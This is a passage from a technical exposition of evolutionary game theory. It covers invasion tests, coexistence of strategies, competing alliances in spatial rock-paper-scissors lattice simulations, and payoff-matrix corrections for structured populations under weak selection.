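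Sometimes an invader spreads at first and then dies out. *The Resident Strikes Back* (2001) describes a model of organisms that breed once and then die, annuals after one year and biennials after two. Without biennials, the annual population alternates between two sizes, so conditions alternate too. Biennials with the right timing can therefore invade even if they survive or reproduce less well than annuals. Much inferior biennials may then coexist with the annuals, but the invasion of slightly inferior ones shifts the annuals' cycle to a different phase, and the biennials die out.

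This requires a resident that can persist in more than one state. In the replicator equation, a strategy on its own has only one state, because its share is always 1, but a set of several strategies can have two. For instance, the strategies in Game 2 can settle at equal shares or end with strategy 1 alone. A fourth strategy that invaded the equal mixture might push the population towards strategy 1 and then disappear.

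A single invasion test is more trustworthy for a slight mutant than for a very different newcomer. In *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies*, Geritz (2004) proved for a broad class of models that a successful invader replaces a single resident if the two are similar enough and even a slight difference between them brings a clear advantage or disadvantage. Where slight differences hardly matter, the signs of the two invasion rates still usually predict which of the four familiar pair outcomes occurs. Geritz (2002) found that in most cases the resident can strike back against a similar invader only near a tipping point, where a small change in the resident's strategy would abruptly change the state of its population.

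### Coexistence that invasion tests miss

In Game 2, the mixture with equal shares of all three strategies is stable, even though neither strategy 2 nor strategy 3 can invade strategy 1, which might suggest that the three cannot coexist. After a small disturbance, the population spirals back to this mixture with a period of about 13 time units, and each turn shrinks the disturbance to about 1% of its previous size.

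A standard test for stability also misses this mixture. An evolutionarily stable strategy or mixture resists every rare alternative once nearly everyone uses it. Szabó and Fáth point out that strategy 1 is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in Game 2. Zeeman explained why the equal mixture fails this test but still recovers when disturbed. Extra users of strategy 1 have a slight advantage at first, but their presence helps strategy 3 spread, which removes that advantage. Strategy 2 then displaces the extra users of strategy 3, and the population returns to the equal mixture as this continues.

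The invasion graph of Game 2 can also mislead. It has an arrow from the pair 2 and 3 to strategy 1 alone, because strategy 1 can invade the pair and neither 2 nor 3 can invade strategy 1. But this invasion leads to equal shares of all three strategies. The graph also has a loop from the pair 2 and 3 to the unstable pair 1 and 3, then to strategy 3, and back to the pair 2 and 3, though no population follows the loop's first arrow. *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025) warns that an arrow does not guarantee a real path between two communities.

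*Decompositions of two player games* (2011) gives ranges of payoffs for which, as in Game 2, a stable three-strategy mixture exists alongside a single strategy that no other strategy can invade. It also constructs a similar game with four strategies. In the repeated social dilemma of *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, the test is whether defectors can invade the mixture of cooperators and conditional cooperators. If they can, the equilibrium with all three types is stable.

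The equilibria also depend on how individuals imitate each other. Under the imitation rule in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019), Game 2 has a second equilibrium with all three strategies, at shares of about 57.5%, 8.8% and 33.8%. A second equilibrium of this kind is impossible under the replicator equation.

### How many mixtures are there to test?

With n strategies, there are 2ⁿ − 2 possible mixtures that lack at least one of them, counting single strategies. Testing every missing strategy against every mixture would take n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) invasion rates, including the pairwise ones:

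| Strategies | Pairwise rates | Possible mixtures | Rates for all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 75 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,022 | 5,110 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,048,574 | 10,485,740 |

These are upper limits, because many sets of strategies have no equilibrium. If the analyst knows the payoff matrix, each mixture requires solving only a small set of linear equations, and a computer can easily handle ten strategies. Without a matrix, every entry in the last column could require a separate experiment.

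For simulations, Hofbauer and Schreiber suggest leaving out one strategy, letting the others compete for a long time, and then testing whether the missing strategy can invade the survivors. This approach takes less work and would also suit experiments. Ten strategies would need ten such runs and ten invasion tests. But a single run finds only one −i community, and a different starting mixture may lead to another. In the second five-species example, five runs could have found at most five of the nine communities that mattered.

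## How weak strategies in an alliance defeat stronger ones

An invasion graph shows whether missing strategies can enter a mixture, but two mixtures can also meet after each has settled in its own territory. György Szabó, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and their colleagues, physicists who simulate games on lattices, argue that these meetings decide the outcome when individuals interact only with their neighbours. On this view, whole mixtures compete, and analysts should rank them instead of single strategies. Szabó and Fáth call these mixtures competing associations. Later papers usually call them alliances, meaning mixtures that repel invaders able to beat at least one member on its own.

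### A pair that resists a strategy stronger than either member

Alliances can form even in a well-mixed population. The modified version of Game 4, in which strategy 3 excludes each of the other two, contains one:

| Game 10: invasion rate of | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| strategy 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the earlier calculation showed, strategy 3 cannot enter an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, although it beats each of them alone. Strategies 1 and 2 cannot enter a population of strategy 3 either, because each has an invasion rate of −1.

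The starting shares therefore decide the winner. Suppose that strategies 1 and 2 are equally common and together make up a share s of the population. Each earns 4 × s/2 − (1 − s) = 3s − 1, while strategy 3 earns s, so

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(2s − 1)

The pair takes over if it starts with more than half of the population and disappears if it starts with less. This is bistability, but one of the competitors is a mixture of two strategies, so a list of pairwise outcomes doesn't include it.

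Suppose that the pair fills one region, strategy 3 fills the next, and individuals move at random across the border. In a bistable contest of this form, the side that needs the smaller share of the population to win advances. Both sides need half in Game 10, so the border stays still. If strategies 1 and 2 invaded each other at rate 5 instead of 4, the pair would need only 2/5 and would advance. At rate 3 it would need 2/3 and would retreat. Once each side holds a large territory, the direction the border moves matters more than each side's starting share.

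### How members of an alliance protect one another

The pair in Game 10 survives because its members earn high payoffs from each other. Most lattice models in this literature have no payoffs. Each site holds one individual, and the program repeatedly picks two neighbours at random. If one beats the other, it takes over the loser's site with a set probability. Each site gets an average of one chance to change per simulation step.

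The simplest alliance on a lattice consists of two strategies, P and Q, that never take sites from each other. Suppose that an intruder, X, beats P but loses to Q. X would spread unopposed through a patch that contains only P. But if P and Q often swap places, Qs keep arriving at the edge of X's territory and take the sites back. Likewise, Ps stop an intruder that beats Q but loses to P. In *Emerging solutions from the battle of defensive alliances*, Szolnoki and Chen (2023) call the ability to swap crucial because it brings the right defender into contact with the intruder.

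Three strategies in a loop do not need to swap sites, because they constantly take sites from one another. *Equal partners do better in defensive alliances* (Blahota, Blahota and Szolnoki, 2020) describes the mechanism for a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose an intruder, E, beats B but loses to A. When E invades a patch of B, A is already advancing into the same patch, because A also beats B. A removes both E and the remaining Bs. C later replaces A, and B replaces C, so B eventually returns to the area.

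### A loop of three against a neutral pair

Both kinds of alliance can occur among the same four strategies. Dobrinevski, Alava and colleagues (2014), in *Mobility-dependent selection of competing strategy associations*, based their example on strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that can produce, resist or be sensitive to each of two toxins. Strategy A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A, B and D form a loop, and A and C are neutral. Each alliance has an answer to every outsider:

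| Alliance | Intruder | Member it beats | Member that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | B | C | A |
| A and C | D | A | C |
| A, B and D | C | D | B |

In a large, well-mixed population, a short calculation shows which alliance survives. Let w₁ be the rate at which A replaces B, w₂ the rate at which C replaces D, l₁ the rate at which D replaces A, and l₂ the rate at which B replaces C. With a, b, c and d for the four shares, A grows at the per-head rate w₁b − l₁d and C at the rate w₂d − l₂b. In the sum w₂ ln a + l₁ ln c, the terms with d cancel, so the sum changes at the rate

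b(w₁w₂ − l₁l₂)

A and C survive if the product of their winning rates exceeds the product of their losing rates. If the product of their winning rates is smaller, C dies out, and A, B and D cycle until chance removes two of them. This cycle depends on B replacing D, but the rate at which B does so has no effect on which alliance wins.

Dobrinevski and colleagues then set all the rates equal, so that only chance decides which alliance wins in a well-mixed population. On a lattice of 256 × 256 sites, the winner depended instead on ε, the rate at which neighbours of different types swapped places. Starting from a random arrangement with equal shares, C soon died out at ε = 0.04, and the loop of A, B and D filled the lattice. At ε = 0.08, B and D died out, leaving a motionless patchwork of A and C.

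To find the swapping rate at which the winner changed, the researchers filled one half of a smaller lattice with the loop and the other half with the pair, and measured how fast the border moved. The loop advanced when swapping was rare and retreated when it was frequent. When each half started as a random mixture of its strategies in equal shares, the border stood still at a swapping rate of about 0.0535.

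The shares within the pair mattered too. At ε = 0.03, the loop advanced quickly into an area that was 95% A but slowly into one where C was common, because only C can stop D. The pair has infinitely many possible compositions, all static when left alone, but they differ in how well they resist attack.

### Pairs that beat larger alliances

In Szolnoki and Chen's 2023 model, an alliance of two strategies competes with an alliance of four. Strategies 1 to 4 form a loop in which each takes sites from the next with probability α. Strategies 5 and 6 swap places with probability β when they are neighbours. Contests between the alliances are balanced, because strategy 5 beats 2 and 4 but loses to 1 and 3, and the results are reversed for strategy 6. Each of these invasions succeeds with probability γ. The loop could drive out strategy 5 or strategy 6 if either were present without the other.

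The pair won under most conditions. With γ = 0.9, it beat even the fastest loop (the highest α) once β exceeded 0.07, or about one swap in fourteen meetings. With γ = 0.2, a β of 0.015 was enough. Szolnoki and Chen attribute the difference to the loop's defense, which works poorly when the two alliances rarely invade each other. The loop won only when β was very low and α was high. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.04, for instance, it needed an α above about 0.53.

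When both α and β were low, all six strategies survived. Strategies 1, 2 and 6 form a loop in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 6 and 6 beats 1. This loop would normally remove strategy 5, which loses to 1, but 5 survives by swapping places with 6, and the four strategies form a stable mixture. The model has four such mixtures, each made of two neighbouring members of the original loop together with 5 and 6. Patches of these mixtures grow and shrink at one another's expense, and together they keep all six strategies alive.

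The surviving strategies can change repeatedly as one rate rises, even if every pairwise winner stays the same. When Szolnoki and Chen increased γ at α = 0.2 and β = 0.014, the survivors were first the pair, then the loop, then all six strategies, then the pair again and finally all six again. A prediction based only on which strategy beats which would be the same in all five cases.

*Oppressed species can form a winning pair in a multi-species ecosystem* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2022) models a winning pair made of strategies that do badly elsewhere. Strategy 0 takes sites from strategy 1 with probability p, and 1 takes sites from 0 with probability 1 − p. Strategies 2 and 3 swap places with probability β. Between the pairs, 0 beats 2, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 0, each with probability 1.

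Without swapping, all four strategies coexist in a loop if p is between 0.31 and 0.69. Above that range only 0, 1 and 3 survive, usually with 3 the rarest. Below it only 0, 1 and 2 survive, usually with 2 the rarest. But when Szolnoki and Perc allowed swapping at p = 0.5, the two oppressed strategies took over the whole lattice once β exceeded 0.0221, or about two swaps in every hundred meetings. At p = 0.3 the threshold was 0.0285. It was highest when p was close to 0 or 1, where the three-member loops have nearly equal rates and are hardest to beat.

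Strategies 2 and 3 both belong to the four-strategy loop, so their takeover can start from small mixed patches of the two anywhere in the loop's territory. These patches are barely visible at first, because swaps are much rarer than invasions. But they last, and as they spread they cut the loop's territory into islands. The loop can't persist on a small island, because chance soon eliminates all but one strategy, which the pair can easily replace. With β = 0.06 on a 400 × 400 lattice, the pair had taken over within 700 steps.

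These results fit a broader pattern in which smaller alliances generally do better, a conclusion for which Szolnoki and Perc cite *Competition among alliances of different sizes* (De Oliveira and Szolnoki, 2022). That paper compared alliances in a model whose six strategies include loops of three and a loop of four. A larger loop needs more members in the same area before it can work. However, a large loop with strong and equal invasion rates can beat smaller loops whose rates are low or unequal.

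### Does faster turnover make an alliance stronger?

Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2007), in *Cyclical interactions with alliance-specific heterogeneous invasion rates*, compared alliances with different internal invasion rates. An alliance's survival did not rise or fall steadily as the difference in rates grew. Later papers cite the work for a simpler rule, that the faster loop wins. This might be expected because a loop removes intruders by replacing its own members.

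Blahota and colleagues tested whether equal invasion rates help an alliance when the average rate is held fixed. Their six strategies form two loops of three. In one loop, every member takes sites from the next with probability 0.5. In the other, the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which have the same average. They let the loops settle for 5,000 steps in separate halves of a 900 × 900 lattice, then allowed invasions across the border, and the loop with equal probabilities won.

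The slowest invader in the unequal loop ends up with the most territory, an effect known as survival of the weakest. The loop loses because it forms large patches of a single strategy, which a rival loop with small patches and quick turnover can easily invade. Speeding up one of the unequal invasions often weakened the loop further, even though it raised the loop's average speed, because it also made the patches more uneven.

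A further simulation supports this explanation. Blahota and colleagues kept the three probabilities but drew one at random for each invasion, so no member was consistently slow. The two loops were then equally strong. When the researchers raised one loop's average speed, that loop won, as the original rule predicts. Speed therefore helps a loop if its members share it equally.

The same weakness appears in larger loops. In *Competition of alliances in a cyclically dominant eight-species population*, Park, Chen and Szolnoki (2023) set two four-species loops against each other and added two invasions within one of them. The additions increased that loop's total turnover but favoured one member at the expense of another. When they opened the border between the loops after 20,000 steps, the loop without the extra invasions gradually took over the 1,600 × 1,600 lattice.

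The rule can still fail when a loop's members are equal. Szolnoki and Chen's *When faster rotation is harmful* (2024) describes a loop of equal members that first gains strength and then loses it as it turns faster. Six strategies, numbered 0 to 5, again form two loops. In the even loop, 0 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 0. In the odd loop, 1 beats 3, 3 beats 5 and 5 beats 1. Each strategy also beats the next number, with 5 beating 0. The members of the even loop obstruct one another. For example, if a 4 stands next to a 0, the 0 fails with probability γ when it tries to take a site from a 2 or a 1.

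Obstruction makes the patches in the even loop larger and so more vulnerable. To compensate, Szolnoki and Chen raised the even loop's internal invasion probability to α + δ, while the odd loop's stayed at α. This worked as expected for fast loops. With α = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and invasions between the loops certain to succeed, the even loop won if γ was below about 0.1845 and lost if it was higher.

For slower loops the result was different. With α = 0.2, γ = 0.25 and a success probability of 0.5 between the loops, the odd loop won at small δ. As δ increased, all six strategies coexisted, then the even loop won, then all six coexisted again, and finally the odd loop won once more. The explanation lies in neutral pairs such as 0 and 3, which chance constantly creates along the border between the loops:

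| Extra speed δ of the even loop | Even loop against odd loop | Even loop against neutral pairs | Odd loop against neutral pairs | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low (0.05) | loses | loses | wins | odd loop |
| intermediate | wins | wins | wins | even loop |
| close to the maximum | wins | loses | wins | odd loop |

The pair of 0 and 3 gains ground on the even loop when 3 takes sites from 4, and nothing obstructs that. The loop regains ground when 2 takes sites from 3. When the loop turns very fast, this often fails because there is a 0 next to the 2. If the loop turns fast enough, 3 gains more sites than it loses. The pairs destroy the even loop, and the odd loop then destroys the pairs. The odd loop ends up with the whole lattice, although it would have lost a direct contest with the even loop.

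Replacing a table of single strategies with a table of alliances is not enough to predict the outcome in this case. In the last row, the even loop beats the odd loop, the odd loop beats the neutral pairs, and the neutral pairs beat the even loop, so the alliances form a rock-paper-scissors loop. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing that the border between the even and odd loops produces the neutral pairs.

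### Testing mixtures against each other

A mixture that lasts when some strategies are absent is called a subsystem solution. In a model without mutation, every subsystem solution is also a possible final state of the full game, because a strategy that is absent cannot appear. Several may be stable on their own at the same parameter values, and the question is which one would replace the others. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, set out a procedure for finding out:

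1. Divide a large lattice into boxes and fill each at random with the members of one candidate mixture.
2. Prevent strategies from crossing between boxes until each mixture has reached its usual shares and pattern of patches.
3. Remove the barriers and measure the average speed at which the border between two mixtures moves. The mixture that gains ground is the stronger one.
4. Repeat the test for all pairs of candidates. A patchwork of boxes that includes every kind of border can often do this in a single run.

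The second step matters because a loop cannot resist invasion until its patches have formed. A fair test also needs boxes much larger than the patches, or chance will remove a strategy from the loop before the competition starts.

The procedure is the spatial counterpart of an invasion graph, but it tests a settled mixture rather than a few rare newcomers, which can change the result. In one of the public goods games that Perc, Jordan and colleagues review, the offspring of a single defector can take over a population of cooperators, but cooperators must start as a sufficiently large block to take over a population of defectors. A test with single mutants would therefore show only the first invasion.

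The main difficulty is the number of candidate sets. Eight strategies form 255, and most soon lose a member, but the analyst has to find out which ones. The 2024 counterexample also shows that where two candidates meet, a mixture that belongs to neither can form. Watching what grows along their border is therefore safer than recording only the winner.

### Two kinds of punishment

The same approach works when strategies spread by imitation rather than by fixed rules about who beats whom. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) places players on a lattice in overlapping groups of five. Contributors pay 1 into a common pot, and the game multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all five members. Defectors pay nothing. Contributors can be ordinary cooperators, peer punishers or pool punishers. Peer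 punishers pay for each defector they fine, while pool punishers pay a fixed fee into a punishment fund, whether or not there is anyone to punish. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

With r = 2, a fee of 0.025, a fine of 0.7 and mild peer punishment that takes little from the punisher's payoff, two loops are stable on their own. In one, defectors beat cooperators, cooperators beat pool punishers because they avoid the fee, and pool punishers beat defectors. The other loop has peer punishers in place of cooperators. Without defectors, cooperators and peer punishers earn the same, so neither has an advantage in a direct contest.

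Szolnoki and colleagues let each of the two loops develop in its own part of an 800 × 800 lattice and then removed the barriers. The loop with peer punishers spread over the whole lattice, and ordinary cooperators disappeared. Peer punishers prevailed over cooperators because they belonged to the stronger loop, which comparing the two strategies alone would not have revealed.

A third strategy can even reverse the direction of the border between two others. In a version where peer punishment had a higher cost, 0.8, peer punishers took territory from defectors once the fine exceeded about 1.0 if there were no cooperators. With cooperators present, defectors generally won until the fine reached about 1.48. Punishment reduces the earnings of both sides along the border, so players there do better as ordinary cooperators. These cooperators form a layer one player thick, then spread into the peer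 punishers' territory. Because they don't punish, defectors can follow them in. Once the last punishers have gone, the defectors eliminate the cooperators too.

At fines between about 1.48 and 2.10, the advances and retreats balanced and all three strategies coexisted. Above that range, peer punishers won. Even at fines where defectors generally won, a colony of peer punishers could occasionally outlast the cooperators and take over a large lattice. A single cooperator placed on the colony's border could then restart the reversal.

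A loop can also include mixtures of strategies. Perc, Jordan and colleagues describe a public goods game in which defectors, cooperators and a mixture of defectors and pool punishers replace one another in turn. Every member of a loop can be a mixture. In the standard five-strategy model of *Ambush strategy impacts species predominance and coexistence in rock-paper-scissors models* (2025), strategies 3 and 5 do not attack each other and hold areas together. These areas give way to areas of 2 and 5, then of 2 and 4, and so on round the loop. Each time, one partner is replaced by a strategy that beats it.

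### Tolerant players and a winner that small lattices hide

*Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) examines a game with eight strategies. Defectors and cooperators behave as before, and loners stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. Five tolerant strategies, M₀ to M₄, count the defectors in their group and take part only if there are few enough. M₁ contributes only if there are none, and M₂ only if there is at most one. All five pay an inspection cost, whether they take part or not.

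With an inspection cost of 0.35, Szolnoki and Perc compared the loop of defectors, cooperators and loners with a mixture of defectors, cooperators and the tolerant players M₁ and M₂. They gave each group half of a 2,400 × 2,400 lattice, separated by a barrier that they removed after 20,000 steps. The loop won at r = 2.80, but the mixture with tolerant players won at r = 2.81. Both groups were stable alone at both values and looked much the same just before the barrier was removed, so observing them separately would not have revealed the change in winner.

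At slightly higher values of r, a mixture of only M₁ and M₂ can beat all the other strategies, including defection. Szolnoki and Perc showed this at r = 2.97. They started all eight strategies at random on a 200 × 200 lattice, and within 1,000 steps only defectors and M₂ remained. Although the simulation could have been stopped there, they inserted small blocks of cooperators, loners and M₁. The loners and then the cooperators died out again, but M₁ and M₂ together drove out all the defectors in about 1,300 steps.

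Of the two tolerant strategies, M₂ is good at removing cooperators and loners, whose presence prevents tolerant players from doing well, while M₁ can beat defectors. In the first run, M₁ died out before M₂ could remove the cooperators and loners. If cooperators die out before M₁ does, the two tolerant strategies win.

The size of the lattice affects which strategy dies out first. For some parameter values, the mixture of M₁ and M₂ never emerged from random starts on lattices of 500 × 500 sites, but it always emerged on lattices of 6,000 × 6,000. The runs on the smaller lattices all failed to identify the strongest mixture, even though each had 250,000 players.

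### Why small lattices mislead

Researchers often start simulations from a random arrangement to give every strategy the same chance, but this can favor mixtures that form quickly. A pair can form almost anywhere within a few steps, while a loop of four needs all its members in one area and time to develop its pattern. On a small lattice, the mixtures that form first may eliminate a strategy that a stronger but slower-forming mixture needs. On a very large lattice, the slower-forming mixture will probably form somewhere and can then spread.

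In one of Szolnoki and Chen's 2023 simulations, on an 800 × 800 lattice, the neutral pair overran nearly everything, and after 800 steps all four members of the rival loop survived together in only one spot. The loop grew from that spot, slowly reversed the pair's advance and held the entire lattice after 300,000 steps. If the researchers had simulated only a 400 × 400 part of that lattice, they could easily have missed the spot and reported that the pair won.

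Even averaging over many runs does not remove the error. In Park, Chen and Szolnoki's model with eight strategies, the average share of strategy 5 in one set of runs on 100 × 100 lattices was 6.3%, but no run ended with that share. In most runs, strategy 5 either went extinct or ended at 25%.

Preparing the starting state gives reliable results with much less computation than enlarging the lattice. In the contest between the pair and the loop of four at β = 0.04, random starts still gave ambiguous results on a 3,200 × 3,200 lattice. When each alliance began with half of the space, 800 × 800 sites were enough to locate the change of winner reliably. In the punishment game, Szolnoki and colleagues found that even at parameter values where a loop of defectors, cooperators and pool punishers is the most stable solution, most random starts with 25 million players ended with only defectors or only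 pool punishers. To test the loop against peer punishers, they replaced half of a settled population of 1.44 million with peer punishers, and the loop recovered the lost territory.

Szolnoki and Perc argue that a winning mixture can be relevant to real populations even if it needs millions of players to emerge, because once formed it can persist in a very small population. The large lattice only ensures that every starting arrangement occurs somewhere, and in reality a rare arrangement may need only time, or people who deliberately create it. The block of M₁ players that overturned the result on a 200 × 200 lattice supports their argument.

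But their reply concerns which mixture would win once it exists, and an analyst may want to predict what a particular population will do. If 40,000 players start at random and never try a lost strategy again, defectors and M₂ would usually be the better prediction. If lost strategies return in groups, as they might through migration, the mixture of M₁ and M₂ becomes more plausible. If they return one mutant at a time, the contests between large territories are not enough to predict the outcome, because a lone M₁ player may die out before it has any neighbours to cooperate with.

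## Does spatial structure change only the numbers?

In the lattice simulations of alliances, small changes in how often neighbours swapped or attacked could change the winner. Other researchers treat space more simply, arguing that when payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, interacting with neighbours has the same effect as changing some entries in the payoff matrix. An analyst could then correct the matrix and use all the methods for well-mixed populations, and pairwise invasions would still be enough to predict coexistence.

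### Correcting the payoff matrix

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, worked out such a correction for populations in which every individual has the same number of neighbours, k, with k at least three. They assumed weak selection, so the strategies' shares change slowly while clusters form quickly. Once the clusters have formed, the fraction of a strategy-i user's neighbours who also use strategy i is on average

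[(k − 2)xᵢ + 1]/(k − 1)

If each individual has three neighbours and 10% of the population uses a strategy, 55% of those users' neighbours also use it. A strategy's payoff against itself therefore matters more than in a well-mixed population.

The shares still follow a replicator equation, but with the payoff pᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ in place of pᵢⱼ. The correction bᵢⱼ depends on how strategies spread. Written with the invasion rates aᵢⱼ, Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas are:

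| Rule | How strategies spread | Correction bᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| birth-death | fitter individuals reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour | (aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)/(k − 2) |
| imitation | a random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, favouring fitter ones | [3(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ) + k(pᵢᵢ − pⱼⱼ)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |
| death-birth | a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the site | [aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ + k(pᵢᵢ − pⱼⱼ)]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |

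The Fermi rule, applied to random neighbours, has the same correction as birth-death updating. In every case bⱼᵢ = −bᵢⱼ, so one strategy gains what the other loses. The diagonal entries do not change, so the corrected invasion rate is aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ.

One of Ohtsuki and Nowak's examples is a game between cooperators and defectors:

| Game 11: payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
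| cooperator | 5 | 0 |
| defector | 8 | 1 |

With three neighbours each, the corrected invasion rates are:

| Population | Cooperators into defectors | Defectors into cooperators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| well mixed | −1 | 3 | defectors exclude cooperators |
| birth-death | −5 | 7 | defectors exclude cooperators |
| imitation | −1 | 3 | defectors exclude cooperators |
| death-birth | 1 | 1 | both coexist at equal shares |

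Space can thus turn exclusion into coexistence, but only under one of the three rules.

The formulas also show that invasion rates from a well-mixed population may not be enough to make the correction. Suppose that both payoffs against a cooperator in Game 11 were 4 units lower, at 1 and 4. The invasion rates in a well-mixed population would still be −1 and 3, but the corrected rates under death-birth updating would be −2 and 4, and defectors would win. The corrections for imitation and death-birth updating depend on the difference between what each strategy earns against its own kind, which the invasion-rate matrix leaves out. An analyst could still get this difference from pairs, but would have to measure payoffs as well as growth.

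### The same correction in a loop of three

With three strategies, the correction can decide whether a loop lasts. Ohtsuki and Nowak use this version of rock-paper-scissors:

| Game 12: payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| strategy 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| strategy 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |

Strategy 2 excludes strategy 1, strategy 3 excludes strategy 2, and strategy 1 excludes strategy 3. As before, the three coexist if the product of the winning invasion rates exceeds the product of the sizes of the losing ones. For k = 3, the products are:

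| Population | Winning rates | Losing rates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| well mixed | 4 | 6 | ever wider cycles |
| birth-death | 150 | 168 | ever wider cycles |
| imitation | 37.5 | 31.5 | coexistence |
| death-birth | 9.4 | 2.6 | coexistence |

The pair outcomes are the same in all four rows, so a table of winners would not show the difference. The corrected matrix does predict it, without any test of three strategies together.

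In zero-sum games, the correction multiplies every invasion rate by the same number. The graph then affects only the speed of change.

### Proofs for lattices

Ohtsuki and Nowak's method tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores longer-range correlations. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that the method assumes an infinite population and a network without triangles, so an individual's neighbours are never neighbours of each other.

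Cox and Durrett (2015), in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, reached a correction of the same form without this approximation. They started from a population in which payoffs have no effect and everyone copies random neighbours. Each individual's strategy then has a line of ancestry that wanders from site to site, and two lines merge if they meet. Take an individual, one of its neighbours, and a neighbour of that neighbour. Let q₁ be the probability that their three lines never meet, and q₂ the probability that the last two merge but never meet the first. The birth-death correction is then

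bᵢⱼ = (q₂/q₁)(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)

The ratio q₂/q₁ replaces 1/(k − 2), and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The theory applies only to lattices of at least three dimensions. In one or two dimensions, any two ancestral lines eventually meet, so without selection the patches of each strategy grow without limit.

In *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett used the corrected matrix to prove coexistence. His proof for three strategies uses a function that becomes infinite as any strategy nears extinction and decreases over time whenever a strategy is close to extinction. If the corrected replicator equation has such a function, all three strategies coexist on an infinite lattice when selection is weak enough.

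The proof does not work if the corrected matrix contains a bistable pair, as Game 2 does. Durrett also left open the case in which the replicator equation has two stable outcomes. He expected the winner to depend on which way the border between them moves, as in Game 10. Another of his open problems was to find a general condition for coexistence in rock-paper-scissors loops on a lattice.

How weak selection must be depends on the size of the population. Cox and Durrett let payoffs change fitness by an amount proportional to w and considered a lattice of N sites in d dimensions, with opposite edges joined. For a million sites in three dimensions, their results distinguish three ranges:

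| Selection strength w | What happens |
|---|---|
| far above 1/10,000 | the corrected matrix governs each neighbourhood, but shares can differ between regions |
| far below 1/10,000 but far above 1/1,000,000 | the whole population follows the corrected replicator equation |
| far below 1/1,000,000 | selection has no noticeable effect |

Space most clearly changes only the numbers in the middle range of selection strength, between 1/N and N^(−2/d). There, lines of ancestry cross the whole lattice before selection has much effect, so no region can develop differently from the rest.

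Chance can also eliminate a strategy in a small population. Wang, Li and Szolnoki describe a game between cooperators and defectors on a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating, for which Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula predicts a stable mixture with about 47% cooperators. One strategy soon took over by chance when selection was very weak, but both persisted when selection was ten times stronger. Selection can therefore be weak enough for the formula to apply but too weak to keep both strategies in the population.

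### Two coefficients for any number of strategies

Other researchers ask which strategies are most common on average when mutation keeps reintroducing all of them. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011) proved in *Multiple strategies in structured populations* that, under weak selection, population structure affects the answer only through two numbers, σ₁ and σ₂. These structure coefficients depend on the network, the updating rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs or the number of strategies.

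With n strategies, selection favours strategy i if its average share exceeds 1/n. Let Rᵢ be the average payoff in row i of the matrix, Cᵢ the average in column i, S the average on the diagonal and M the average of the whole matrix. Strategy i is favoured if

[σ₁(pᵢᵢ − S) + Rᵢ − Cᵢ] + σ₂(Rᵢ − M) > 0

The square bracket averages the comparisons between strategy i and each rival when only those two are present. The other term measures competition among all strategies at once, when they are equally common.

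Game 4 shows why both terms matter. Its matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so the bracket is zero for every strategy, and competition in pairs favours none of them. But when all three are equally common, strategy 3 earns 2/3 on average, while the population average is 4/3. The two terms for strategy 3 therefore add up to −(2/3)σ₂, so selection disfavours it whenever σ₂ is positive.

In a large, well-mixed population, σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is the population size times the mutation rate. If mutations are very rare, σ₂ is close to zero in any population structure, and pairwise comparisons are enough to predict the result. This agrees with the chain of takeovers, in which the population spent a third of the time at each strategy in Game 4. Tarnita and colleagues conjecture that when mutations are frequent, the second term outweighs the first in many processes, and population structure stops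 mattering.

An analyst needs a game with three strategies to find both coefficients. Two-strategy games reveal only the combination

σ = (2σ₁ + σ₂)/(2 + σ₂)

Once the analyst knows σ₁ and σ₂ separately, they apply to games with any number of strategies.

Tarnita and colleagues applied the formula to unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players who live on separate islands and sometimes move between them. They assumed that strategy mutations are very rare. When cooperation's benefit is less than three times its cost, repeated play alone cannot push defectors below a third of the population, however long the games last. In one of their examples, where the benefit is twice the cost, defectors fall below a third only if there are both enough islands and enough rounds.

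However, the formula does not predict coexistence. Under weak selection, every strategy has an average share close to 1/n, and mutation prevents any from disappearing permanently. In Game 4, the formula gives strategy 3 an average share slightly below a third, although strategy 3 dies out under the replicator equation.

This formula is linear in the payoffs, but a condition for coexistence on an infinite lattice contains products of payoffs, as do the three-strategy equilibrium shares calculated earlier from n₁, n₂ and n₃. Cox and Durrett were puzzled by the difference between the formula and the lattice condition. They attribute it to the two results holding for different strengths of selection. They recovered the linear formula in the middle range of the table above, with mutation much stronger than selection.

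### When weakness is an advantage

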